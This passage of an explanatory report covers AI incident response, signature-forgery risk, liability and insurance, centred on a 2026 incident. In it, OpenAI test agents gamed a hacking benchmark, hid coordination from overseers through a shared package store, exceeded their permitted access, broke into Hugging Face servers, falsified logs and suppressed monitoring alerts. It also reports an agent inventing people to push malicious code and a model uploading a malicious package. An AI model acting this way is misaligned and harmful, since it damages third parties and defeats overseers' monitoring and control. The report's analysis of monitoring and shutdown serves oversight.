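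Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding the more ambitious version. It allotted £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple designed to develop world models, tools for checking proofs, and trial applications in areas such as energy. A controller that ran part of a real grid more cheaply than existing software, with a guarantee that engineers accepted, would answer Dickson better than another paper. Work on software security can proceed without such a controller, because a program's behaviour is much easier to model than a grid's.

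### If someone can forge a signature

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms, so outsiders can't tell whether the findings affect signatures, encryption or both. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the findings don't affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by mid-2027, instead of several years from now.

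In the DNA machine, someone who could forge signatures could sign a false pair of neighbours on either side of a forbidden hash. The checker would work correctly and still approve the order. Its proof of correctness would remain valid, because the proof assumes that nobody else can sign for the trusted body. Chip location checks, chip licences and agent IDs depend on the same assumption. Verifying the signature software wouldn't help, since this shows that a program follows an algorithm, not that the algorithm is hard to break.

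The post-quantum standards aren't beyond doubt either. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked a National Security Agency warning of 2 December to Anthropic's other work, on lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of those standards. The joint statement says that the newly announced weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers. Those papers do concern ML-DSA, a signature standard that new equipment is supposed to adopt. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (CIRG, 2026), by a group of cryptographers, the new attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which were already far out of reach. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) agrees that lattice-based cryptography isn't broken. Still, Anthropic told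 users that it was "somewhat less confident" in the two standards' mathematics over the long run.

A laboratory may keep a synthesiser for ten or fifteen years, a long time to rely on one signature scheme. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the agency's warning that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. The standard remedy is what NIST calls cryptographic agility, the ability to replace algorithms while keeping systems secure and running.

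Cryptographic agility, the ability to replace one scheme with another, is hard to achieve in provable contracts because they rely on hardware that nobody can secretly alter. If the machine accepts no updates, its original scheme can't be replaced. If it does accept them, it normally verifies them by checking a signature, so an attacker who has broken the old scheme can sign a malicious update. The owner has to replace the scheme before anyone breaks it, or the machine has to contain a second scheme from the start.

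CIRG encourages hybrids, which combine signature schemes with different mathematical foundations. A machine that requires both signatures stays secure as long as either scheme does. If each scheme had a 5 percent chance of failing during the machine's life, and the failures were unrelated, the chance of both failing would be 0.25 percent. Hash-based signatures, which NIST has already approved for firmware, would be a sensible choice to combine with ML-DSA because they don't depend on lattices. The failures may not be entirely unrelated, though, since an AI good enough at mathematics to break one scheme might also make progress on the other.

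## Reporting, investigating and stopping dangerous incidents

Limits and proofs prevent only the harm that somebody foresaw. When they fail, people have to notice what is happening, work out who or what is responsible, stop it and repair the damage. The best-documented response to an attack by AI agents followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face detected the break-in but couldn't identify the attacker. OpenAI took another week to discover that the agents were its own.

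### How the attack unfolded

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must use a particular software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of text, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access, and had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do. But the agents shared a store of software packages and began using it to leave each other messages. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report.

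| 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One left a note during training, asking others for a missing file | Nobody reacted |
| Late May | Some reached the internet without permission | A team at OpenAI saw this and some of the messages |
| 27 June | Some scanned OpenAI's research network | Staff investigated an alert and decided the test could continue |
| 4–7 July | Heavy activity crashed the package store | Staff found that agents had taken control of the store, rebuilt it and restarted the tests |
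| 8–10 July | They set up a new message board, got online and found 14 leaked Hugging Face credentials | Nobody at OpenAI noticed |
| 11–13 July | They ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers and copied four private code repositories | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut them off |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announced the attack |
| 19–20 July | They took over a research cluster at OpenAI | OpenAI investigated an alert, stopped the tests and linked them to the attack |
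| 21 July | | OpenAI announced that its models were responsible |

OpenAI therefore had three chances to stop the agents before they targeted Hugging Face. The staff who investigated the June alert worked out that the agents were using the store as a message board. But the leaders who handled the July crash didn't understand what the messages meant, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The company had no rule requiring anyone to act on the warnings.

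Hugging Face did better. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its monitoring system uses a language model to sort security alerts and detected the attack by connecting several of them. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct events from its log in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to help because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so it had to switch to an open-weight model on its own computers. It advises other companies to have such a model ready before an incident.

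OpenAI traced the agents partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned its own systems. While following it up, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because of the attack (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). It had also found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence. The two companies had been in touch on 17 July, but only because OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, wanted to know whether its data was safe.

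### What METR could and couldn't examine

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to study the agents' behaviour. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They read or scanned about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

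METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale to the public. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 percent soon took part.

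The agents mainly wanted to cheat on the test. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Agents stuck on such tasks soon worked out the flags by other means, but they believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained them. They hoped to find records at Hugging Face showing how the scorer worked, so that they could fake a legitimate solution. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack gained the agents nothing and they could have submitted their flags days earlier.

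Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. OpenAI describes one that paused over this but carried on after another agent posted "GO" and gave it six minutes. A few refused to take part. The agents had no apparent wish to harm Hugging Face. This is somewhat reassuring about their motives but not about the danger, since several hundred agents did serious damage for the sake of a test score.

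METR's investigation was limited. OpenAI set the period it covered, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with METR on seven questions. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked, or the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. METR couldn't run the research model, because OpenAI had locked it away. It could ask for records but not search OpenAI's systems for them.

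The evidence was also less reliable than its volume suggests. About 7 percent of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. There was far too much text for three people to read, so METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to analyze it. METR noticed no lies in their analysis but says it might have missed some. The counts of agents and messages are probably about right, since METR checked them in several ways, but the accounts of what agents were thinking deserve more caution.

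OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says this removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in the text. But it admits it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and says this affected its decisions about drafting and redaction, though it stands by its findings. An investigator with a legal right of entry wouldn't have this worry, because it wouldn't need an invitation.

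### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI says its new monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But it tested the monitors on the same incident it had used to improve them, so they may do worse on an unfamiliar one.

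OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe cases. In the July attack, a Hugging Face server first leaked secrets to the agents at 04:38 on 11 July. Working credentials were on the message board by 05:04, and the agents first ran their own commands on a server at 16:07. If staff had stopped the agents an hour after the first leak, they would have been 34 minutes too late to keep the credentials off the board, but more than ten hours ahead of the worst of the attack.

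### The UK test

A week after OpenAI's announcement, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had an incident of its own. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access to test their hacking abilities, according to its *Incident Report*. On 28 July its security team noticed data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had stopped all the runs and isolated the machines.

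AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm. It told GitHub, the website that hosts the project, and helped to clean up what the agents had left there.

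AISI contained the incident quickly but detected it slowly. The behaviour began on 25 July, but nobody was monitoring the test itself, so it went unnoticed until general network security caught it. Anthropic was even slower to detect four incidents in its own hacking tests, in which a configuration mistake had connected Claude models to the real internet. It found three in July by searching about 141,000 old transcripts. The fourth dated from January and was discovered in August only because Anthropic was collecting transcripts for METR.

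### A response system compared with air-accident investigation

A full response system has seven steps: detecting the incident, notifying the authorities, preserving the records, investigating independently, containing the danger, repairing the damage and publishing the lessons. Aviation has had all seven for decades. The table compares American aviation practice with the main AI laws.

| Step | EU | California | New York (from January 2027) | Air accidents |
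|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Developers must keep track of serious incidents | No monitoring standard; the public can report too | As in California | Usually obvious; airlines also report many near misses |
| Notification | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Immediately |
| Records | Developers must document incidents; the code says to keep the documents for five years | No specific duty to preserve evidence | As in California | Operators must preserve wreckage and recordings |
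| Investigation | Commission can demand information and access to models | No dedicated investigator | No dedicated investigator | Independent agency with subpoena power |
| Containment | Commission can restrict or recall a model | No special power to stop one | No special power to stop one | Regulator can ground a type of aircraft |
| Repair | Commission can require fixes | Developers must publish how they would respond | As in California | Regulator can order repairs to every aircraft of a type |
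| Lessons | No duty to publish a report on each incident | Yearly summary | Yearly report | Public report on each accident |

The event that starts a reporting deadline matters more than the deadline's length. Suppose that all three AI regimes had applied on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. A report would have been due in New York by 23 July, in Brussels by 25 July under the code's five-day limit for serious cyberattacks, and in California by 4 August. Hugging Face had cut the agents off on 13 July, so none of these reports would have helped it. New York's 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains, so a company that investigates slowly can also report later.

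It isn't clear that California's law covered the attack. AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* gives loss of control of an agent as an example of a reportable incident, but SB 53 counts it only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round its controls, provided that this materially increases catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. METR found that the agents wanted to fool an automated scorer, not people, so lawyers could dispute whether this provision applies. Most of the EU's duties depend on a model having been put on the market, and the model that did most of the damage never had been. A law that covered any unauthorised access to someone else's computers would avoid both problems.

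An incident report to California has to contain only the date, a short plain description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model, according to the law's text on CounselStack, a legal database. New York requires the same information. Californians can't obtain the reports through public records requests, and companies may black out trade secrets even in the copies that legislators see, according to CalMatters (2025). Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says it is unclear what will follow from a report. California's first yearly summary is due on 1 January 2027.

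When an aircraft crashes in the United States, the operator must call the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) immediately and leave the wreckage alone. The NTSB runs the investigation and decides what goes into the report, but the manufacturer takes part because it knows the aircraft best. Under international rules, a preliminary report normally follows within 30 days. The NTSB can make recommendations, but it can't ground aircraft or fine anyone. The Federal Aviation Administration has 90 days to reply to recommendations addressed to it. Lawyers can't use the NTSB's conclusions about the cause as evidence in a suit for damages. This protection, which AI companies don't have, makes it easier for companies to be candid.

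An AI investigator would need some powers that the NTSB doesn't need. Unlike wreckage, logs can be falsified by the agents themselves, so the records should go to a system that neither the agents nor their test environment can alter. Investigators would also need a sealed copy of the model to run experiments on. Anthropic's own incidents suggest that such experiments can change the explanation of what happened. In July the company reported that Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. After rerunning parts of the incidents with altered evidence, it concluded that the models had favoured whatever interpretation let them continue.

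Voluntary investigations are improving. Anthropic has given METR eight weeks, with an option to extend, and access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and has allowed its employees to share confidential information. A full investigation would also trace the behaviour to particular training runs and determine whether the developer's remedies address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. But Anthropic and OpenAI could each choose whether to give METR access, while an airline cannot refuse an accident investigation.

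### Tools for stopping and undoing harm

| Tool | Who can use it today | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling credentials | Whoever issued them | Seconds, once someone knows which to cancel |
| Suspending a model | Its developer or host; in the EU, the Commission can order it | Minutes for one service, days to find every copy; an order has no fixed timetable |
| Shutting down a data centre | Its owner; some grid operators in a power emergency | Minutes, unless it has backup generators |
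| Rolling back transactions | The bank, exchange or database owner | Minutes to weeks |
| Circuit breaker | Whoever runs the system | Less than a second |

Cancelling credentials is the quickest way to shut an agent out of a service, and it harms few others. It fails if the agent has stolen credentials that nobody knows about. If the agent has the key that creates credentials, it can make new ones as fast as the owner cancels them, so the owner has to replace the key and everything that depends on it. Hugging Face cancelled the credentials it knew the attacker had and began replacing others as a precaution.

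OpenAI's experience suggests that suspending a model can be difficult. The company blocked the ExploitGym test on 20 July and reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the research model and closely related models. On 29 July it found another version still running. It therefore needed nine days to turn everything off, even with full authority over its own computers. SB 53 does nothing to prepare for this problem. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of an earlier draft, the bill doesn't require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down, unlike a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. American officials could ask a court for an injunction. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department an emergency power, but it isn't law.

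A data centre's owner can cut the power in minutes, but this also cuts off service to every other customer in the building. Most governments lack specific legal authority to order such a shutdown because of what an AI is doing. A Texas law passed in 2025 requires very large new electricity users, including data centres, to install equipment that allows them to be disconnected from the grid in an emergency. Legislators wrote it to prevent blackouts, but the same equipment could be used for other purposes if the law allowed it. Many data centres have enough diesel to run for a day or more without the grid, so officials would still need the owner's cooperation or people on site to shut them down.

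### Rollbacks and circuit breakers

A rollback requires a record of the system's earlier state and someone with the power to restore it. If an agent deletes a database that was backed up an hour earlier, the owner loses only an hour of work. Payments are harder to reverse because the recipient may have already spent the money. If an agent wrongly pays a supplier $10,000 and the supplier uses it to pay its staff, reversing the payment shifts the loss to the supplier, which did nothing wrong. Card payments have rules for who bears such losses, but most wire transfers are final unless the recipient's bank agrees to return the money.

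After the Flash Crash of 2010, US exchanges cancelled trades made at prices at least 60 percent above or below those just before the crash and let the others stand. The threshold was arbitrary, but it let the exchanges settle thousands of trades quickly. Companies that use AI agents could agree on similar rules in advance, for example that any payment an agent makes outside its permissions can be reversed within 24 hours.

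In rare cases, users of a cryptocurrency network have agreed to reverse even a confirmed payment. In June 2016 an attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $50 million, from an investment fund on the Ethereum network. A month later most of the network's users adopted new software that moved the money back. Others refused on principle, and the network split in two. Users could not coordinate a reversal like this for every bad payment an AI agent makes.

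Circuit breakers stop activity before there is too much to undo. US exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7 percent, which happened four times in March 2020. They halt it again at 13 percent and end trading for the day at 20 percent. An AI company could similarly suspend a test automatically if agents that should be isolated write too much to a shared system. In July, more than 50 agents sent over a thousand messages within a few hours of the first message on the main board, more than two days before the attack on Hugging Face. The crash of 4 July was, in a sense, an accidental circuit breaker that stopped the agents until people switched them back on.

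Badly chosen limits can worsen the problem they are meant to stop. China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016 and suspended it within a week, because traders who saw the limit approaching rushed to sell before trading stopped. An agent that knew its limits could stay just below them, or do as much as possible before reaching them. Keeping some limits secret would help, as would measuring things that an agent needs for its plan, such as the amount of data leaving the network. The harm from a false alarm also varies. Suspending a test for an hour does little harm, but suspending an agent that schedules ambulances could kill someone, so that agent needs a simpler system to take over.

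### An AI on many machines

The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's computers, but the published reports don't describe any theft of the models' weights. OpenAI could therefore stop the agents by stopping its own models. A model is harder to stop when copies of it run on machines its developer doesn't control, which can happen if the weights are stolen or public, or if the model copies itself.

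Suppose there are N copies, that they multiply by a factor g between one clean-up and the next, and that each clean-up misses a share s of them. After k clean-ups, the expected number left is

N × (g × s)^k

The number of copies shrinks only if g × s is below 1, where g is the factor by which copies multiply between clean-ups and s is the share that each clean-up misses. If copies double every day, a fairly thorough daily clean-up works better than a much more thorough weekly one. Starting from 1,000 copies, a daily clean-up that misses 10 percent makes g × s 0.2, and fewer than one copy is likely to remain after five days. If the same clean-up is weekly, g is 128, and there will be 12,800 copies after the first one.

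Hardware requirements would slow the spread of copies. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up a terabyte, so it needs at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few private computers have that much memory, so most copies would have to run in data centres, where owners can look for them. Copies of small open-weight models could run almost anywhere, which would make them harder to find.

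Police already clean malicious software off computers whose owners don't know they have it. In 2024 and early 2025, the FBI obtained court warrants to delete a Chinese spying program called PlugX from about 4,200 American computers, working with French police who had found a way to make it delete itself. This is a useful precedent, but the operation took months of preparation, the program didn't change its behaviour in response, and a US warrant has no force abroad.

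*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a report by Elika Somani and colleagues for the American research organisation RAND, examines how governments should prepare. It argues for agreeing in advance on what counts as loss of control, which warning signs should trigger a response and who has to act. OpenAI's three missed chances are good evidence for this, since its staff saw the signs but had no agreed threshold for stopping the test.

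### RAND's global options

A second RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (2025), by Michael Vermeer, considers what governments could do if an AI had already spread around the world. It examines three options, each likely to do enormous damage or fail.

One option is to shut down the internet so that copies of an AI can't communicate or spread. A government can do this within its own country, as Egypt's did in January 2011, when it ordered providers to disconnect and most of the country's networks went offline within about an hour. Nobody has the authority to do it worldwide, and the internet consists of tens of thousands of separate networks designed to route around failures. In the United States, a 1934 law lets the president close communications facilities during a war or the threat of one, though lawyers disagree about how far it covers the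 internet. Copies would keep running on the machines they had already reached, while the shutdown would stop card payments, disrupt hospitals and food deliveries, and cut off many of the people trying to organise the response.

Another way to stop the AI is to detonate nuclear weapons high above the atmosphere, producing an electromagnetic pulse that can damage power grids and electronics over a wide area. An American test in 1962, about 400 kilometres above the Pacific, put out streetlights in Hawaii, some 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged several satellites. Covering the world's data centres would take many such explosions. People would die as water, heating and hospitals failed, and another nuclear power might mistake the first explosion for an attack. Shielded data centres with their own generators might survive, so the AI could keep running after the society trying to stop it had collapsed.

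The remaining option is to release other software that hunts down the AI's copies, or that spreads to machines and uses up the computing power the AI needs. This could work without destroying any hardware, but the software would have to break into millions of innocent people's computers, and it might get out of control too. A small precedent is Welchia, a worm released in 2003 that removed another worm called Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. Welchia generated so much traffic that it disrupted the networks it was meant to help.

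These options are mostly useful as an argument for acting earlier. Cancelling a credential on 10 July would have caused almost no disruption, and stopping one company's tests costs some money and causes some delay. Once only global options remain, governments would be choosing between disasters with very little information. They could still prepare for the least destructive option, for instance by working out which domestic networks they could isolate without cutting off hospitals.

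### What a shutdown leaves behind

Even a shutdown that works perfectly doesn't reverse the effects of what an AI has already done. OpenAI switched off its research model, but that didn't undo the copying of Hugging Face's private code. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 systems installed it. Stopping the model would not have removed the package from those systems.

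A shutdown also doesn't stop people the agent has persuaded or paid to continue its work, or machines that are offline when responders look for them. In the UK test, an agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Stopping only the first agent would have left those accounts and instructions available to the later ones.

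## Legal liability, insurance and legal status for agents

Liability law decides who pays for the damage that remains after an agent is shut down. Suppose a marketing firm sends an agent to collect business addresses. The agent breaks into a clinic's booking system and deletes a month of appointments, which costs the clinic $200,000. The clinic finds out whose agent it was, sues, proves that the firm was careless or the agent defective, and collects damages. Other firms hear about the case and take more care, so the law also affects agents that are never involved in a lawsuit.

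Judge Learned Hand expressed carelessness as a formula in a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. A defendant is negligent if it skipped a precaution for which

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the chance of the harm it would have prevented and L is the size of the loss. If the agent had a 5 percent chance of causing the $200,000 loss, P × L is $10,000, so the firm was negligent if a $4,000 sandbox would have stopped it. A firm that expects to pay for such losses will buy the sandbox without being sued.

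Each step of a lawsuit is harder when an agent did the damage:

| Step | What the clinic needs | What an agent changes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the defendant | A trail from the damage to a person or company | It may have used stolen credentials or a pseudonymous account |
| Proving what happened | Logs from the clinic, the firm and the model provider | Others hold most of the logs, and the agent may have falsified some |
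| Proving fault or defect | A duty of care that someone broke, or an unsafe product | The developer, the firm and anyone who retrained the model can blame one another |
| Collecting damages | A defendant with money or insurance | A tiny firm can run an agent that does enormous damage |

These weaknesses reduce what a careless company expects to pay:

expected payment = P × q × min(L, A)

Suppose a startup's agent has a 1 percent chance each year of doing $1 billion of damage, so the expected harm is $10 million a year. If victims would trace the harm and win half the time, and the startup can pay at most $100 million, it expects to pay only $500,000 a year. It would therefore lose money on a $2 million safeguard that removed the risk, even though the safeguard would prevent far more harm than it cost. Part of the gap between expected harm and expected payment comes from the defendant's limited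 assets, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

### Fault, defect and duty

The clinic's easiest target is probably the marketing firm, which chose to use the agent. To sue the developer for negligence, the clinic would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care to a stranger. American courts readily find such a duty when someone creates a foreseeable risk of physical injury, but less readily when the loss is only financial. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles, California's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that local businesses that had lost only income couldn't recover it through negligence claims. Much of the known damage from agents is copied data, downtime and staff time, so this limit could defeat many claims.

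Product liability requires proof of a defect but not of carelessness, and American courts disagree about whether software is a product. Florida's June 2026 suit against OpenAI over ChatGPT may help settle the question. It has ten counts, including two for negligence and two for product liability, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. A court may presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence when ordered to. Only individuals can claim, so the clinic would get nothing, but a patient whose illness worsened because of a lost appointment might get compensation.

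### When an AI hides its origin

Omohundro considers liability flawed but workable for today's AI, and unworkable for AI that can think as well as people. Lawsuits already take years, and juries are unpredictable. A very capable system could also erase the audit records, or attack through a retrained open-weight model to make the attack look anonymous or like someone else's work. In the formula, q and the expected payment would both fall towards zero, however rich the developer was.

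The evidence from 2026 on tracing agents is mixed. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. But OpenAI did trace the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. Known incidents will make tracing look easier than it is, because nobody can count the agents that hid successfully.

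Omohundro's remedy within liability law is a provenance record for every model, showing who created it and who has changed it since. Some Sony cameras already sign photographs cryptographically to show that nobody has altered them. A similar system for models might work as follows:

1. A developer trains a model on a cloud provider's servers. The provider computes a hash of the weights and signs a record that contains the hash and the developer's name.
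2. When another company retrains the model, its provider signs a new record that points back to the first.
3. Before running the model, a host recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the record.
4. Social networks, email providers and drone makers refuse models that have no valid record.

An agent ID identifies the agent's operator, while a provenance record shows who built or altered the model. If another company had removed the model's safeguards before the marketing firm downloaded it, the record would help the clinic sue that company too.

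Changing a single parameter changes the hash, so a model that someone retrains at home has no valid record. Omohundro accepts that nobody can police the whole internet and relies on services to turn such models away. This could work for a cloud host or a drone maker, which can inspect the weights before running them. It works less well for an email provider, which sees only a message and must trust the sender's claim about which model wrote it. Like an ID check, refusing service does nothing to stop a break-in such as the one at the clinic. Omohundro would rather prevent the harm with provable contracts.

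### Courts and agents that act for others

Hadfield and colleagues note that courts can already hold people accountable for AI agents through tort, property and company law. Employers generally pay for harm their employees do on the job, even when the employees ignored instructions. Nearly every American state also has a law under which a contract made by an "electronic agent" can bind the agent's user, even if no person reviewed the contract.

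In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave them wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

An employer can avoid liability if the employee was doing something unrelated to the job. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to score well on a test OpenAI had set them, so they look more like overzealous employees than employees pursuing something unrelated to their work. That comparison helps victims, but American law doesn't treat software as an employee, so a court would have to extend the rule.

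Existing law therefore works well for assigning responsibility once the facts are known, but it helps victims much less when they can't trace the agent or the defendant can't pay.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. He claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law and that its practices are a public nuisance (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). He wants the court to stop those practices, make OpenAI return money that people lost because of them, and impose penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant responsible. According to Boone, Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from those practices.

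The size of the penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the court counted each of the roughly 700 agents that joined the attack as one violation, the total would be $1.75 million per defendant, a negligible sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted each of a million Californians whom OpenAI had misled about safety, the total would be $2.5 billion. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, partly under the same law.

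California Attorney General Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. He argues that OpenAI knew its models could find new vulnerabilities and behave deceptively, deliberately removed safeguards during tests, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He also says OpenAI misled the public by promising secure tests and constant oversight.

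The warnings that OpenAI's staff saw between May and early July support the claim that the harm was foreseeable. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a test of hacking ability carries an obvious risk of hacking. It may therefore not help OpenAI to argue that nobody expected hundreds of agents to cooperate against another company.

The public nuisance claim is less certain because courts disagree about how broadly that law applies. Paint companies agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million to settle a California nuisance case over lead paint, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected a nuisance claim over opioids in 2021.

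OpenAI responded that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point is a weak legal defence. In 1932 an American court held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, even though most of the industry lacked them too. If every laboratory knew of the problem, the harm was also easier to foresee.

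Other companies face similar claims. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed with three other nonprofits, names Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX as well as OpenAI. The incidents it lists include an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. The nonprofits want a court order rather than damages.

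California's investigation also shows how hard it is to get records. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to the complaint, OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Park reports that fifteen Republican attorneys general have separately demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence of the July attack. A clinic has no subpoena power until it sues, so it would have less evidence than any of these attorneys general.

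Boone reports that Bonta also cites OpenAI's own disclosures, including the October report and the company's November research on monitoring. These are fair evidence, but using them gives every AI company's lawyers a reason to recommend publishing less. Governments could weaken that incentive by protecting some safety reports from use in lawsuits, as American law does for the conclusions of air-accident investigators.

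The case has barely begun, and Bonta has yet to prove anything in court. He wrote in a newsletter on 22 November that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. Even if Bonta wins, the judgment may not settle what a private victim could collect, because the state doesn't have to prove any one victim's losses.

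### What insurers cover and exclude

Insurance raises the amount a defendant can pay. It also gives the insurer a reason to inspect the insured company and charge more if it finds careless practices.

Some insurers now sell cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025 the Canadian firm Armilla began offering policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses caused by AI errors. AIUC, a startup launched the same year, combines insurance with AIUC-1, a standard for agents that involves outside audits and regular adversarial tests. A company can also be certified under ISO/IEC 42001, but that standard applies to how the company manages AI, not to whether a particular agent is safe.

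Other insurers are excluding AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion that removes coverage for almost any use of AI from several kinds of business policy. The marketing firm could therefore find out after the accident that its policy doesn't cover what its agent did to the clinic.

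Insurers have good reason to be nervous because many customers use the same few models. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance a year of making a $1 million claim, so the insurer expects to pay $100 million a year. If the claims are unrelated, it will hardly ever pay more than $130 million. If they all come from one flaw in one model, each year it has a 99 percent chance of paying nothing and a 1 percent chance of paying $10 billion. The average is the same, but very few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss.

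Governments can make insurance compulsory, as they do for cars. In the United States, the operator of each large nuclear power plant must buy $500 million of cover. If an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed compulsory insurance for AI developers, who would need more cover for more dangerous models. Weil would also let courts award punitive damages for smaller incidents that could easily have become catastrophes, because nobody could collect damages after the catastrophe itself.

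A shared fund would suit the leading developers, since there are only a few of them and each would want the others inspected. But a $16 billion fund would cover only 1.6 percent of the cost of a $1 trillion disaster, and the public would bear most of the rest. Compulsory insurance is also hard to enforce on small operators. About one in seven American drivers is uninsured even though cars have licence plates, and anonymous agents would be harder to trace.

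### Companies run by agents

Argentina's government sent Congress a bill in late May 2026 that would give legal personality to companies managed by AI, according to Gestión's *Milei entra en disputa por su defensa en otorgar personalidad jurídica* (2026). Legal personality, or personhood, lets a company own property, sign contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. The bill would replace a company law from 1972.

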